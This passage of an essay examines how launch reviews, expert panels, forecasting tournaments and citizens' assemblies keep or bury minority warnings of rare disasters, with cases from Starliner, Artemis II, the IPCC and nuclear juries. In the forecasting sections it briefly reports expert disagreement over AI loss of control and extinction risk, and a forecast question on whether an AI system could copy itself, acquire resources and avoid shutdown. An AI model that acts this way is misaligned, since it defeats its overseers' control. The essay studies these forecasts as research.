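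In February 2026, NASA published an independent team's investigation of Boeing's Starliner capsule. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, the team interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. Some thought that managers at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme, which had hired Boeing, presented the data too optimistically. One said that opposing them felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt that NASA staff had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Several recalled shouting. Meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them in case the astronauts' return was decided at one of them.

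Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, quotes a passage on how some people stopped objecting. Programme leaders seemed to have decided before hearing every view, and the investigators concluded that this created "organizational silence". One interviewee recalled colleagues asking why they should bother, since "He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." The interviews took place after the capsule had come back empty, so people may have remembered their doubts as stronger than they were.

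The doubters nevertheless got their way. They had an advantage because the astronauts were safe on the station and would stay there by default until NASA made a decision. At an August briefing described in The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?*, NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, recalled that managers had asked people whether they had all the data they needed, and most had said no. Officials added that there was nothing yet to formally dissent from, because the agency had not settled on a plan.

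Some of the doubters also worked outside the commercial crew programme. They included staff of the space station programme, flight operations and NASA's technical authorities, who are engineering and safety specialists independent of a project's managers. In the passage Roberto quotes, the investigators report that these groups felt ignored. It took an intervention through NASA's governance system to ensure that engineers analysed more data before the final decision. The discussions became more productive later in the summer, after Boeing changed some key staff.

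The extra work strengthened the case for caution without proving that the thrusters would fail. Ground tests showed that heat made a Teflon part swell and block the flow of propellant, but engineers still could not predict how much use the thrusters could take on the way home. In the final decision, senior managers treated this uncertainty as a reason not to put people aboard. It would have counted against the doubters if they had needed to prove the capsule unsafe.

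NASA could also bring the astronauts home in a SpaceX Dragon capsule. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) notes that by the time Starliner docked, it had completed every main objective that needed a crew. If NASA heeded the warning and it was a false alarm, the astronauts would spend some extra months in space, two colleagues would lose their places on the next Dragon, and Boeing would lose some of its reputation. Losing the crew would be so much worse that even a slightly higher risk in Starliner made Dragon the better choice. Some interviewees suspected that managers who had worked on the shuttle were slow to see this because a shuttle crew usually had no other way home.

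On 24 August, NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. Officials called the decision unanimous, and one described the discussions as tense but not heated. The safety panel, whose members had watched some of the meetings, praised the process and reported that NASA had presumed the capsule was risky and demanded proof that it was safe. Some of the 66 interviewees remembered the opposite. Both accounts could be accurate if the interviewees were describing early working meetings and the panel was describing the final reviews. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that the panel later found that NASA's failure to declare a mishap during the flight had left staff unsure who had the authority to decide.

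Starliner landed safely in September. A programme manager said after the landing that the astronauts would have survived the flight, though he still thought leaving them behind was right. By then a thruster on the crew section had failed, and the investigators found that losing its one remaining backup would have killed anyone aboard. The safety panel thought this failure confirmed "the wisdom of the decision". But the debate had been about thrusters of a different design in another part of the craft, so although the failure shows that flying home in Starliner was riskier than many people thought, it does not show that the doubters were right about those thrusters.

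Warnings about the thrusters had been less successful before launch. Tests before 2019 had shown that they might overheat, and some had failed on both uncrewed flights, yet NASA accepted the risk. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), more than thirty scheduled launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". Many witnesses believed that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. NASA acknowledged that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. Schedule pressure and loyalty to the programme were therefore the main reasons the warnings were overruled before launch, and hierarchy made dissent difficult afterwards. The search for agreement probably helped the doubters, since it gave them time to collect more evidence.

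### Artemis II and what a safe return can prove

NASA's Orion capsule first flew around the Moon in 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. Large pieces of its heat shield broke off during the return. Engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the shield's material, Avcoat, because it was less porous than they had expected. NASA kept the same design for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts, but changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere. Marín (2026) explains in *Artemisa II* that the new path was meant to cut the shield's exposure to high temperatures from 20 minutes to 13, so that less gas would build up.

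Several experts objected publicly, as Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate* reported before the flight. Ed Pope, a specialist in heat-shield materials, put the shield's chance of failing between one in five and one in 50. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut, criticised NASA for not testing the new path without a crew first. But Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, who had taken part in NASA's review of the damage, thought the agency had done enough to make the risk acceptable. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said he had full confidence in the shield.

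NASA heard this warning and rejected it openly. The agency had explained the damage, changed the flight path to prevent a recurrence, and defended the decision in public. Pope was not persuaded that the new path dealt with all of the risk. He pointed out that NASA already planned a different shield for Artemis III, and that waiting for one would have delayed Artemis II further. The schedule therefore limited what NASA was willing to do about the warning, even though the agency had heard it.

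Artemis II splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. Like a safe first year for the ammonia tank, that is only weak evidence against the critics. Before the flight, an onlooker might have thought the risk was equally likely to be 10%, which is within Pope's range, or 0.1%, which stands in for NASA's confidence. The safe return would lower the probability that the 10% figure was right from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.999), or about 47%.

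With Pope's lower figure of one in 50 instead of 10%, one safe flight lowers the chance that the figure is right only from 50% to 49.5%. Lowering the odds that it is right to 1 to 20 would take 157 safe flights, more than the shuttle made in thirty years. Pope had said before the launch that the mission would probably succeed.

The shield's condition is potentially much better evidence. In October, NASA (2026) reported that the shield had performed as expected. Inspectors found nine places where charred material had come off, compared with 103 on Artemis I. How much this should change the onlooker's mind depends on how the shield might have failed. If the danger was that large pieces would break off, as in 2022, the chance of a shield this clean might be 5% on the 10% view and 80% on the other. If the danger was instead a rare hidden flaw in one block, nearly every safe flight would bring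 back a clean shield on either view, so the two chances might be 75% and 80%.

| What the onlooker knows | Chance that the 10% figure is right | Average risk on a similar flight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 5.1% |
| The crew returned safely | 47% | 4.8% |
| The shield was also clean, and the danger was pieces breaking off | 5% | 0.6% |
| The shield was also clean, and the danger was a rare hidden flaw | 46% | 4.6% |

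The chances of a clean shield are invented, but comparing them shows what the two sides would still have to argue about. NASA said that gas inside the shield had caused the damage and that a different path would prevent it. The inspection strongly supports that explanation, but it is much weaker evidence about dangers that leave no marks on a shield that survives. It also gives no reason to think the old shield would be safe on the old path. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) notes that NASA plans to use a more porous version of Avcoat from Artemis III onwards, so the agency has moved away from the material the critics distrusted.

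None of this evidence was available when NASA decided to fly. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely before the launch would have put the risk to the crew at about one in 20, and the inspection can't make that risk acceptable in retrospect. Whether the decision was sound depends on how well NASA's tests and calculations justified a much lower figure at the time.

### What a record of failures leaves out

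Both shuttle disasters followed warnings that managers had overruled or stopped, but that doesn't show that ignored warnings usually come true. If engineers had raised comparable warnings before only four of the shuttle's 135 flights, and managers had ignored them all, half of those warnings would have been followed by disaster. If engineers had raised one before every flight, 1.5% would have been. The inquiries' findings are consistent with either rate, because neither inquiry counted the objections raised before flights that landed safely. The inquiries also could not count the disasters that NASA prevented by heeding warnings.

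Hindsight makes a missed warning look more obvious than it was. After an accident, investigators know which part failed and can search for documents about it. After Challenger, they found a memo that Boisjoly had sent to Lund six months before the accident. But NASA's files also described many other ways to lose a shuttle. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the shuttle had 4,222 components whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. If almost any of these had failed, investigators could probably have found a document in which one person described the danger and another accepted it.

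This only partly excuses Thiokol's managers, because Boisjoly and his colleagues gave a specific warning rather than adding to a long list of possible failures. They named a particular part, a temperature and the next morning's launch, and the engineers who knew the seals best agreed. Still, the Commission's view that senior managers would almost certainly have stopped the launch is partly a guess, because it could not know how much weight they would have given the O-rings among their other concerns.

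Near misses could fill some of the gaps, but organisations do not always investigate them. Starliner's loss of control cost a hundred times the threshold for NASA's most serious class of mishap. According to NASASpaceflight, the agency did not declare one at first, partly out of concern for the programme's reputation, and the programme first investigated itself. Without the later independent inquiry, the public would have no record of what the 66 interviewees thought of the meetings. The Artemis II objections are on record largely because a former astronaut and other specialists took them to the press.

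## Expert panels and forecasting tournaments

A launch review ends in a decision, but an expert panel produces a document or a number that other people then decide how to use. The panel can therefore remain worried about a disaster through every meeting without a coastal engineer who reads only the summary table ever learning of it.

### How the climate panel agrees its text

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes a full assessment every five to seven years. Governments and organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau of experts selects the authors. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, explains that the authors meet repeatedly and argue towards wording they can all accept, rather than voting. If they fail, they can describe rival interpretations, or express their uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities. "Likely" means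 a chance of at least 66%, so a "likely range" can leave up to a one-in-three chance that the truth lies outside it. Government delegates must then also agree on the summary for policymakers, line by line.

The IPCC's best-known difficulty with a tail risk came in its 2007 Fourth Assessment Report, which left rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of its sea-level projections. New observations had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the models predicted. If that ice sheet disintegrated, the sea could rise by three to six metres over centuries to millennia.

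In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues interviewed assessment authors and ice specialists and identified at least four options for projecting sea-level rise. The assessment authors could have used the models and warned readers about their faults, shown several rough estimates side by side, or labelled their figures as a probable lower bound. Instead they added up the contributions they could calculate reasonably well and assumed that the ice would keep flowing at about its current rate, which gave a rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100.

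Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, blamed the drive for agreement. In extracts published by Grist, they pointed out that the new range was narrower than the range in the panel's 2001 report and had a lower maximum, although scientists had just learned they understood the ice less well than they had thought. The 2001 summary gave a figure for West Antarctica's possible contribution after 2100, but the 2007 summary did not mention West Antarctica.

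In *A closer look at the IPCC report*, Solomon, Alley and colleagues accused these critics of making misleading statements. Susan Solomon had co-chaired the working group that produced the range. The column heading in the report's table stated that the figures excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. The text gave an example in which faster flow would add 10 to 20 cm, and warned that the rise could be larger still. The critics replied that people remember a number in a prominent table and often ignore its caveats.

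The text around the range warned of faster ice loss and gave a reason for leaving it out, so the warning was not really buried. But other people went on to use the range without the warning. Calling the range a probable lower bound would have required no new science, and it would have told readers that the figures were likely to be too low.

Oppenheimer and colleagues give another example that is closer to a buried minority warning. Before 1985, scientists assessing the ozone layer relied on models of reactions between gases. A few worried about reactions on the surfaces of particles, which most researchers had discounted and almost no model included. The assessments generally played the problem down until a British team reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The neglected reactions turned out to explain the hole.

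### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues think the ice-sheet decision reflects a wider habit they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and scepticism, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. They also risk their reputations more by overstating damage, which looks emotional, than by understating it, which looks careful. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than the figures in the panel's reports.

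In 1992, NASA researchers found chemicals over the Arctic that could destroy a great deal of ozone, and warned that a hole might open that spring. Late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would issue no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". A hole comparable to some over Antarctica formed over the Arctic in 2011. The 1992 warning had been reasonable, but the agency still received the kind of blame that participants in the *Crying wolf* experiments expected.

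Hansen (2007) suspected that warning about West Antarctica had also hurt scientists professionally. After a 1978 paper by the glaciologist John Mercer raised the possibility that the ice sheet could collapse, Hansen noticed that people who called the paper alarmist "were treated as being more authoritative", and he thought that cautious scientists won research money more easily. This is one climate scientist's impression, and Hansen already sided with those who were worried.

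The panel's record supports the charge of understatement only in part. Its 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. However, the projections in its first report, from 1990, were too high for both temperature and sea level, and the next three reports' projections matched observed temperatures reasonably well. The panel's 2007 claims about hurricanes were somewhat stronger than those of a later expert review. A reviewer for Science Feedback, a site where scientists check media coverage, rejected the broader claim that climate scientists had got the problem badly wrong, saying that their projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

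The 2007 range is still hard to judge because it projects sea-level rise to the end of the century. At the 3.4 mm a year that satellites had recorded by 2009, the sea would rise about 34 cm in a hundred years, well within the range. Whether the upper limit of 59 cm was too low depends on how much the rise speeds up.

Even if scientists do understate dangers, the search for consensus may not be the reason. Brysse and colleagues describe geologists who resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs partly because it seemed too sensational, though no panel was asking them to sign a joint report. Brysse and colleagues suspect that the habit is stronger in groups. They note that individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres of sea-level rise soon after the 2007 report. But those scientists were also using newer methods. Michael Oppenheimer is an author of both critiques,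 so they are not two independent judgements.

A survey of individual specialists gives a slightly better comparison. *Experts say the IPCC underestimated future sea level rise* (Abraham, 2013) describes a study in which 90 sea-level experts gave their own estimates. They thought sea level would likely rise 70 to 120 cm by 2100 under high emissions, while the IPCC's report of the same year gave a range of 52 to 98 cm. Experts answering alone were therefore somewhat more worried than the panel. However, the two groups contained different people, and specialists who felt strongly about the subject may have been more willing to answer a survey.

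The panel later found a way to keep an extreme outcome in its summary without agreeing on how probable it was. In its 2021 Sixth Assessment Report, it projected a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100 under very high emissions. It added a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" describing how the ice sheets might become unstable, and stated that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out. The storyline appears as a dashed line on the same chart as the main projections. But the panel gave no probability for it, so a planner deciding whether to build a higher sea wall has to guess one.

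### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned a similar assessment of artificial intelligence at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. For the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the chair and secretariat tried to reach consensus among advisers nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. Advisers who still disagreed could have their views noted at the end, but only Ireland's representative, Ciarán Seoighe, did so. Seoighe asked for wider coverage of social effects and human rights, and objected that the tone was "excessively negative" and might make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did.

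The only recorded complaint about the level of alarm therefore came from someone who wanted it lowered. The annex can't show whether anyone kept quiet about wanting it raised.

For the latest edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) no longer sought the advisers' agreement. The writing team had full discretion over the content, and the advisers, now nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, gave only technical feedback. A disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. This arrangement makes it harder for one adviser to weaken a warning, but the report has no annex where advisers can record objections that the writers reject.

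The writers instead describe disagreement in the text. Their section on loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can't easily regain it. They report that some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible and others implausible. They attribute the dispute to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will deploy them. They also argue that how severe these outcomes could be may justify attention even if their probability is uncertain.

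Contributors to the AI report hold very different views. Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser, has often warned that AI could wipe out humanity, while Arvind Narayanan, another senior adviser, has argued for treating it as a normal technology. They probably could not have agreed on a single estimate. Describing both positions keeps the warning in the report, whereas the climate panel's 2007 figure left the danger out. But readers can't tell how many people "some experts" refers to, or how likely either group thinks a catastrophe is.

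Bommasani classifies the AI report as a synthesis of evidence, not an attempt to form a consensus. That seems right, and it limits what we can learn from the report about consensus-seeking. The report's procedure, authors and scope all changed between 2024 and 2026, and the technology changed quickly too, so nobody can attribute a difference in tone to the change in procedure.

### Delphi: changing an estimate in private

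Panels that do want a number often use the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s. Experts first answer a questionnaire separately. A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary, typically the median and the range containing the middle half of the answers, and asks them to answer again. In many versions, people whose answers lie outside that range have to give reasons, which the coordinator circulates. After two or more rounds, the coordinator reports the final median.

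Anonymity removes some of the reasons for silence. The welding specialist could write 10% without interrupting the chair, and colleagues could raise their estimates without publicly admitting a mistake. But she would learn that her figure was a hundred times the median. If only she had to write an explanation, lowering her figure would be the easiest way to avoid the work. Since one high estimate can't shift a median, her warning would affect the result only if her reasons persuaded others or the coordinator published the full spread of answers.

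Estimates do converge. In an early experiment by Dalkey and Helmer, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest estimate was about a hundred times the lowest at first, but only about twice the lowest by the end. Dalkey hoped that this convergence would improve accuracy because people who knew little would move towards the middle while people who knew more would hold firm.

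Later research gives this hope partial support. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed comparisons of Delphi with a simple average of people's separate answers, and found that Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies and less accurate in two. In one of their own experiments, participants who saw other people's reasons changed their estimates less readily than those who saw only statistics, but their changes were more often improvements. But in an experiment that Fergus Bolger and colleagues published in 2011, the majority's position had the strongest influence on people's changes of mind. A lone expert is therefore probably safer from majority pressure in a Delphi panel that circulates reasons than in one that circulates only a median. These experiments used questions with checkable answers, so they can't show whether panels that converge on a low estimate of a rare disaster are getting closer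 to the truth.

### Four months of argument about extinction

The largest attempt to test whether debate changes people's estimates of catastrophic risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about 2100.

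The tournament had four stages. Experts and superforecasters first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams with others from their own group, then in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's arguments. No team had to agree on a figure. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers designed the incentives to reward both accurate predictions and written reasons that made other people's predictions more accurate.

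| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction, from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years because of AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction because of AI | 0.4% | 3% |

These figures were taken after all the discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could win money by persuading others. Experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI. A government considering a precaution justified only if extinction risk exceeded 2% would adopt it based on the experts' median but reject it based on the superforecasters'.

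People can evidently keep high estimates through months of contact with others who think those estimates far too high, at least when nobody has to sign a joint answer. This is some evidence that a requirement to agree does more to bury warnings than discussion does, but it is weak because the organisers did not ask any comparable teams to reach a consensus and the participants had little to lose by standing alone. The experts also had others who agreed with them, since a median of 6% means that half of them put the risk of extinction at 6% or more, whereas the welding specialist has nobody on her side.

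People can also hold on to a warning without getting others to act on it. The superforecasters would have been right to keep their estimates if they had heard a good argument and found a flaw in it, but those estimates would have looked the same if they had discounted the argument because it sounded far-fetched.

### Why the two camps disagreed about AI

The organisers followed the tournament with a smaller project in 2023, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. Half were worried experts, whose median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100 was 20%. The other half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, with a median of 0.12%. The odds implied by these estimates differ by a factor of about 200. To move to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if the worried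 experts' view of the world is right as if the sceptics' view is.

The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their views most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the two sides. Neither side moved much during the project.

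The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried experts 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics therefore seem to have doubted how soon the danger would arrive more than whether it existed. Many of them expected society to change slowly and wanted strong evidence before forecasting a break with the past, while the worried experts thought that highly capable AI could itself be such a break. Eight weeks of reading each other's arguments is unlikely to settle this difference, because each side's general picture of the world affects how much weight it gives to every fact.

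### How the early forecasts scored

By mid-2025, the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions. Their Forecasting Research Institute paper, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reported that experts and superforecasters had been almost equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three standard language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

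| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (understanding long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The ratios measure how strongly each result favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. The four results are far from independent, since faster progress in language models would improve all four scores together. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, whereas treating them as a single surprise would give odds of only between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

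The experts may also just expect technology to move faster in general. They did worse than the superforecasters on green technology, where progress was slow. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

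The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Such a rule would also score very well on rare catastrophes in every year except those when one occurred. Good average accuracy on these questions is therefore a poor reason to trust a group's median when one member is warning of a disaster.

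The organisers also could not use short-term accuracy to decide which camp to believe about the long term. When they compared people's scores on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, they found correlations close to zero.

Researchers can measure precisely how far people's estimates moved during a tournament, but they have almost no way to tell whether a 3% or a 0.4% chance of extinction was right. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence against the higher figure, just as a year without an accident is only weak evidence against a high estimate of the ammonia tank's risk. Extinction would strongly favour the higher figure, but nobody would be alive to revise their estimate.

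Questions about the steps that might lead to a catastrophe are more useful. The tournament's next large batch will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a panel of 339 specialists for new forecasts about AI roughly every month. These should show whether the sceptics change their minds as AI advances, and whether worried experts lower their estimates if expected dangers fail to appear. They will reveal more about the pace of AI than about the chance that it ends in disaster, on which the two camps disagreed most.

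## Citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies choose their members by lottery, so most have never studied the danger in question, whereas the climate scientists and superforecasters knew a good deal about their subjects before they began to argue. If one resident in 10,000 has the welding specialist's expertise, an assembly of 100 has about a 1% chance of including such a person. An assembly of that size will almost certainly include someone with a worry that 5% of residents share, but a warning that depends on expert knowledge usually has to come from a witness.

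### From the lottery to the final vote

In 2016 a Royal Commission recommended that South Australia store other countries' high-level nuclear waste for a fee. World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* describes how the state government then consulted the public. A jury of 50 residents chose which parts of the Commission's report everyone needed to discuss. The government held more than 200 public sessions, and a second jury of over 350 people considered under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue the idea. A typical jury has 20 to 40 members, according to *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* by newDemocracy, the foundation that designed the process.

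More than 100 witnesses addressed the second jury, including safety specialists, economists, people from the industry and Aboriginal representatives, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*. With so many witnesses, somebody would probably mention any serious danger, but a lone warning would take up very little of the jurors' time. If one expert in 20 fears a disaster and organisers invite witnesses in proportion, jurors may take that expert for a crank, but if organisers invite one worried expert and one calm one, jurors may think the profession is evenly split.

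A jury of several hundred has to do much of its talking at small tables, which then pass summaries to the whole room. Suppose five members of a 100-person assembly share a fear, and the organisers seat everyone at random at ten tables of ten. If each table passes on only what most of its members support, the fear needs six supporters at one table to reach the whole room, so the five would have to persuade at least one other person. If two supporters are enough, there is still a one-in-three chance that the five all sit at different tables and no table passes the fear on.

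Writers then merge the surviving points. In South Australia, more than 300 jurors produced a 50-page report. At that length, one juror's fear that a ship carrying waste might sink in the harbour could easily become a line about high standards for transport. Nobody would vote against that line, but readers wouldn't learn from it that a juror had feared a disaster.

Merging can also affect the vote. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* recounts that the 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate met over seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals. They voted on related proposals in bundles, so a member who thought one measure was dangerous could vote against it only by rejecting the whole bundle.

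In South Australia, two-thirds of the jurors rejected the waste plan "under any circumstances", and a third supported pursuing it on conditions set out in the report. newDemocracy's *What is a Citizens' Jury?* recommends that a jury's final decision have 80% support, which neither position had. The jurors gave the government much more information by reporting both shares and both sets of reasons than they would have by listing only what 80% of them accepted.

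### How written rules treat a minority

newDemocracy wants a high threshold because it makes jurors look for common ground instead of splitting into two parties. It adds that juries rarely need to vote and are often unanimous. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18 decided by simple majority in secret ballots. In South Korea, the panel on the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors did not have to reach a decision at all. Members filled in a private questionnaire, and the commission running the process had undertaken to recommend whichever side led by more than the margin of error.

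| Process | Support needed | Vote counts | Minority's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| newDemocracy juries | 80% | Only if the jury votes | Jurors may put them in the report |
| Irish assembly | Over 50% | Published for each ballot | No right to a minority report |
| Shin-Kori panel | A lead beyond the margin of error | Published as percentages | Survey asked members for their reasons |

A 5% minority can't win or block a decision under any of these rules, so what matters is how much of its warning remains visible. The Irish method guarantees a count of the dissenting votes. In 2017, for example, members voted 79 to 12 against keeping the constitution's article on abortion in full. But the count doesn't show why the 12 dissented, so a reader can't tell from it whether they had noticed something the 79 had missed.

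newDemocracy's method can preserve the reasons, provided that someone asks for them. A facilitator who sees general agreement and skips the vote is in the same position as the German committee chair who takes silence for consent. The 80% rule gives real power to larger minorities, since in a jury of 40 any nine members can block a decision. It gives none to eight, and it makes a warning harder to adopt, because a recommendation to guard against a danger also needs 32 votes.

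### Nuclear power and waste

Three deliberations on nuclear questions show that discussion can help or hurt the worried side. Japan and South Korea used deliberative polls. In these, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read a balanced briefing, talk in moderated groups, question experts and then answer the questionnaire again in private. Participants never have to agree.

Japan held its poll in August 2012, 17 months after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant. The 285 participants considered how much of the country's electricity should come from nuclear power in 2030. Support for no nuclear power rose from 32.6% in the first survey to 41.1% when participants arrived for the weekend, and to 46.7% at the end. Support for a 15% share fell from 16.8% to 15.4%, and support for 20–25% was 13% at both the start and the end. About 60% of the gain for zero came before the group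 discussions began, while people were reading the briefing and following the news at home. The government announced in September that it would aim to end nuclear power by the end of the 2030s, but the party that won the December election abandoned the plan.

In South Korea, President Moon Jae-in had promised to scrap the two unfinished Shin-Kori reactors, but builders had completed almost 29% of the work. The government paused construction and handed the question to a panel. The process began with telephone interviews of 20,006 people, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*. Participedia, an online catalogue of public deliberations, records that 478 people attended the orientation in September 2017 and 471 eventually voted. Supporters and opponents each wrote a chapter of the 70-page briefing, so the opponents' case was not merged with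 anyone else's.

| Opinion on the Shin-Kori reactors | First survey | Final survey |
|---|---|---|
| Finish them | 36.6% | 59.5% |
| Scrap them | 27.6% | 40.5% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | No such option |

*59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project* (Jung, 2017) quotes the commission's head as saying that members grew more convinced construction should resume, and that many people in their 20s and 30s changed their views. The overall figures suggest a smaller change. Among people who had an opinion at the start, 57% already wanted to finish the reactors. The undecided eventually split in similar proportions, and the move from 57% to 59.5% is within the survey's margin of error. Support for the opponents' position grew by 13 points, although they lost the vote.

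The panel did not dismiss the danger either. Slightly more than half of its members still wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2017). Members could vote to finish two reactors, mainly for a stable power supply, and also vote to reduce reliance on nuclear power, because the questionnaire had a separate question on each. A panel that had to agree on one text might well have dropped the second view as a distraction.

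The people who would suffer most from an accident had little influence. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) criticised the process for allowing too little time and for neglecting residents near the plant, who had become more worried after an earthquake less than 50 km away. A national lottery makes this hard to avoid, since a community of 50,000 in a country of 51 million can expect about half a seat on a panel of 471. Yet in their final answers, many members urged the government to look after local residents' health and help them move. This had not been a major issue earlier, but opponents of the reactors had raised it in their closing presentation. A good advocate can evidently represent people who are absent from the panel, though speaking last probably helped.

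In South Australia the worried side won outright, but fear of an accident was only part of the reason. The New Daily's *SA citizen’s jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016) lists the jurors' concerns as the economics of the plan, trust, safety and a lack of consent, particularly from Aboriginal people. The jury's report records only the jurors' final views, so we can't tell from it whether deliberation made them more worried. World Nuclear News, which covers the industry, complained that the jury was weighted towards people who had opted in. That is a fair concern, since opponents of a waste dump may be more willing to give up three weekends, although every assembly depends on people accepting its invitation. The state premier at first said the debate was not over, but he dropped the plan the following year.

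In both deliberative polls, the side that was ahead at the start gained the most, roughly as group polarisation would predict. But neither poll had a comparison group that read the briefing without meeting, and the decisions differed. Japanese participants were choosing a distant target soon after a disaster, while Koreans were deciding whether to abandon two partly built reactors. The votes are also a poor measure of how people judged the risk of a rare catastrophe. Someone could oppose a reactor because of its cost, or accept one while thinking a meltdown fairly likely.

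### What happens after everyone agrees

All of these bodies disbanded after reporting, but the dangers they discussed remained. *The consensus paradox*, by the political scientists Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer, argues that successful deliberation can damage later discussion of the same issue. Deliberation is supposed to improve decisions because people who disagree test one another's reasons. If they reach consensus, nobody is left to do this testing, although new evidence may call for it.

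They propose three ways this could happen. People may stop developing new arguments because they have no opponent to answer. They may forget the old arguments because they no longer need to defend their position. And anyone who begins to doubt the agreement may keep quiet to avoid looking deviant. On the tank board, reviewers meeting three years after the start-up might remember that all ten signed but not why the mark on the weld had seemed harmless. A new crack would then worry them less than it should.

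An unchallenged agreement can also affect other decisions. In one of their examples, a parliament agrees to ban abortion because it regards embryos as human, and later has to decide whether to allow research on embryos. The same premise bears on that decision, but by then nobody has questioned it for years.

The evidence for the paradox is indirect. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer cite several experiments in which seeking consensus made group decisions worse, and a 1990 meta-analysis in which Charles Schwenk concluded that conflict can improve them. But those studies examined how groups reach decisions, and the paradox concerns what happens afterwards. For conformity they rely on Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave obviously wrong answers after hearing others do so. They acknowledge that nobody had yet tested the paradox itself. To test it, they suggest having groups with different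 levels of initial agreement decide an issue, then giving them new information and asking them to decide again.

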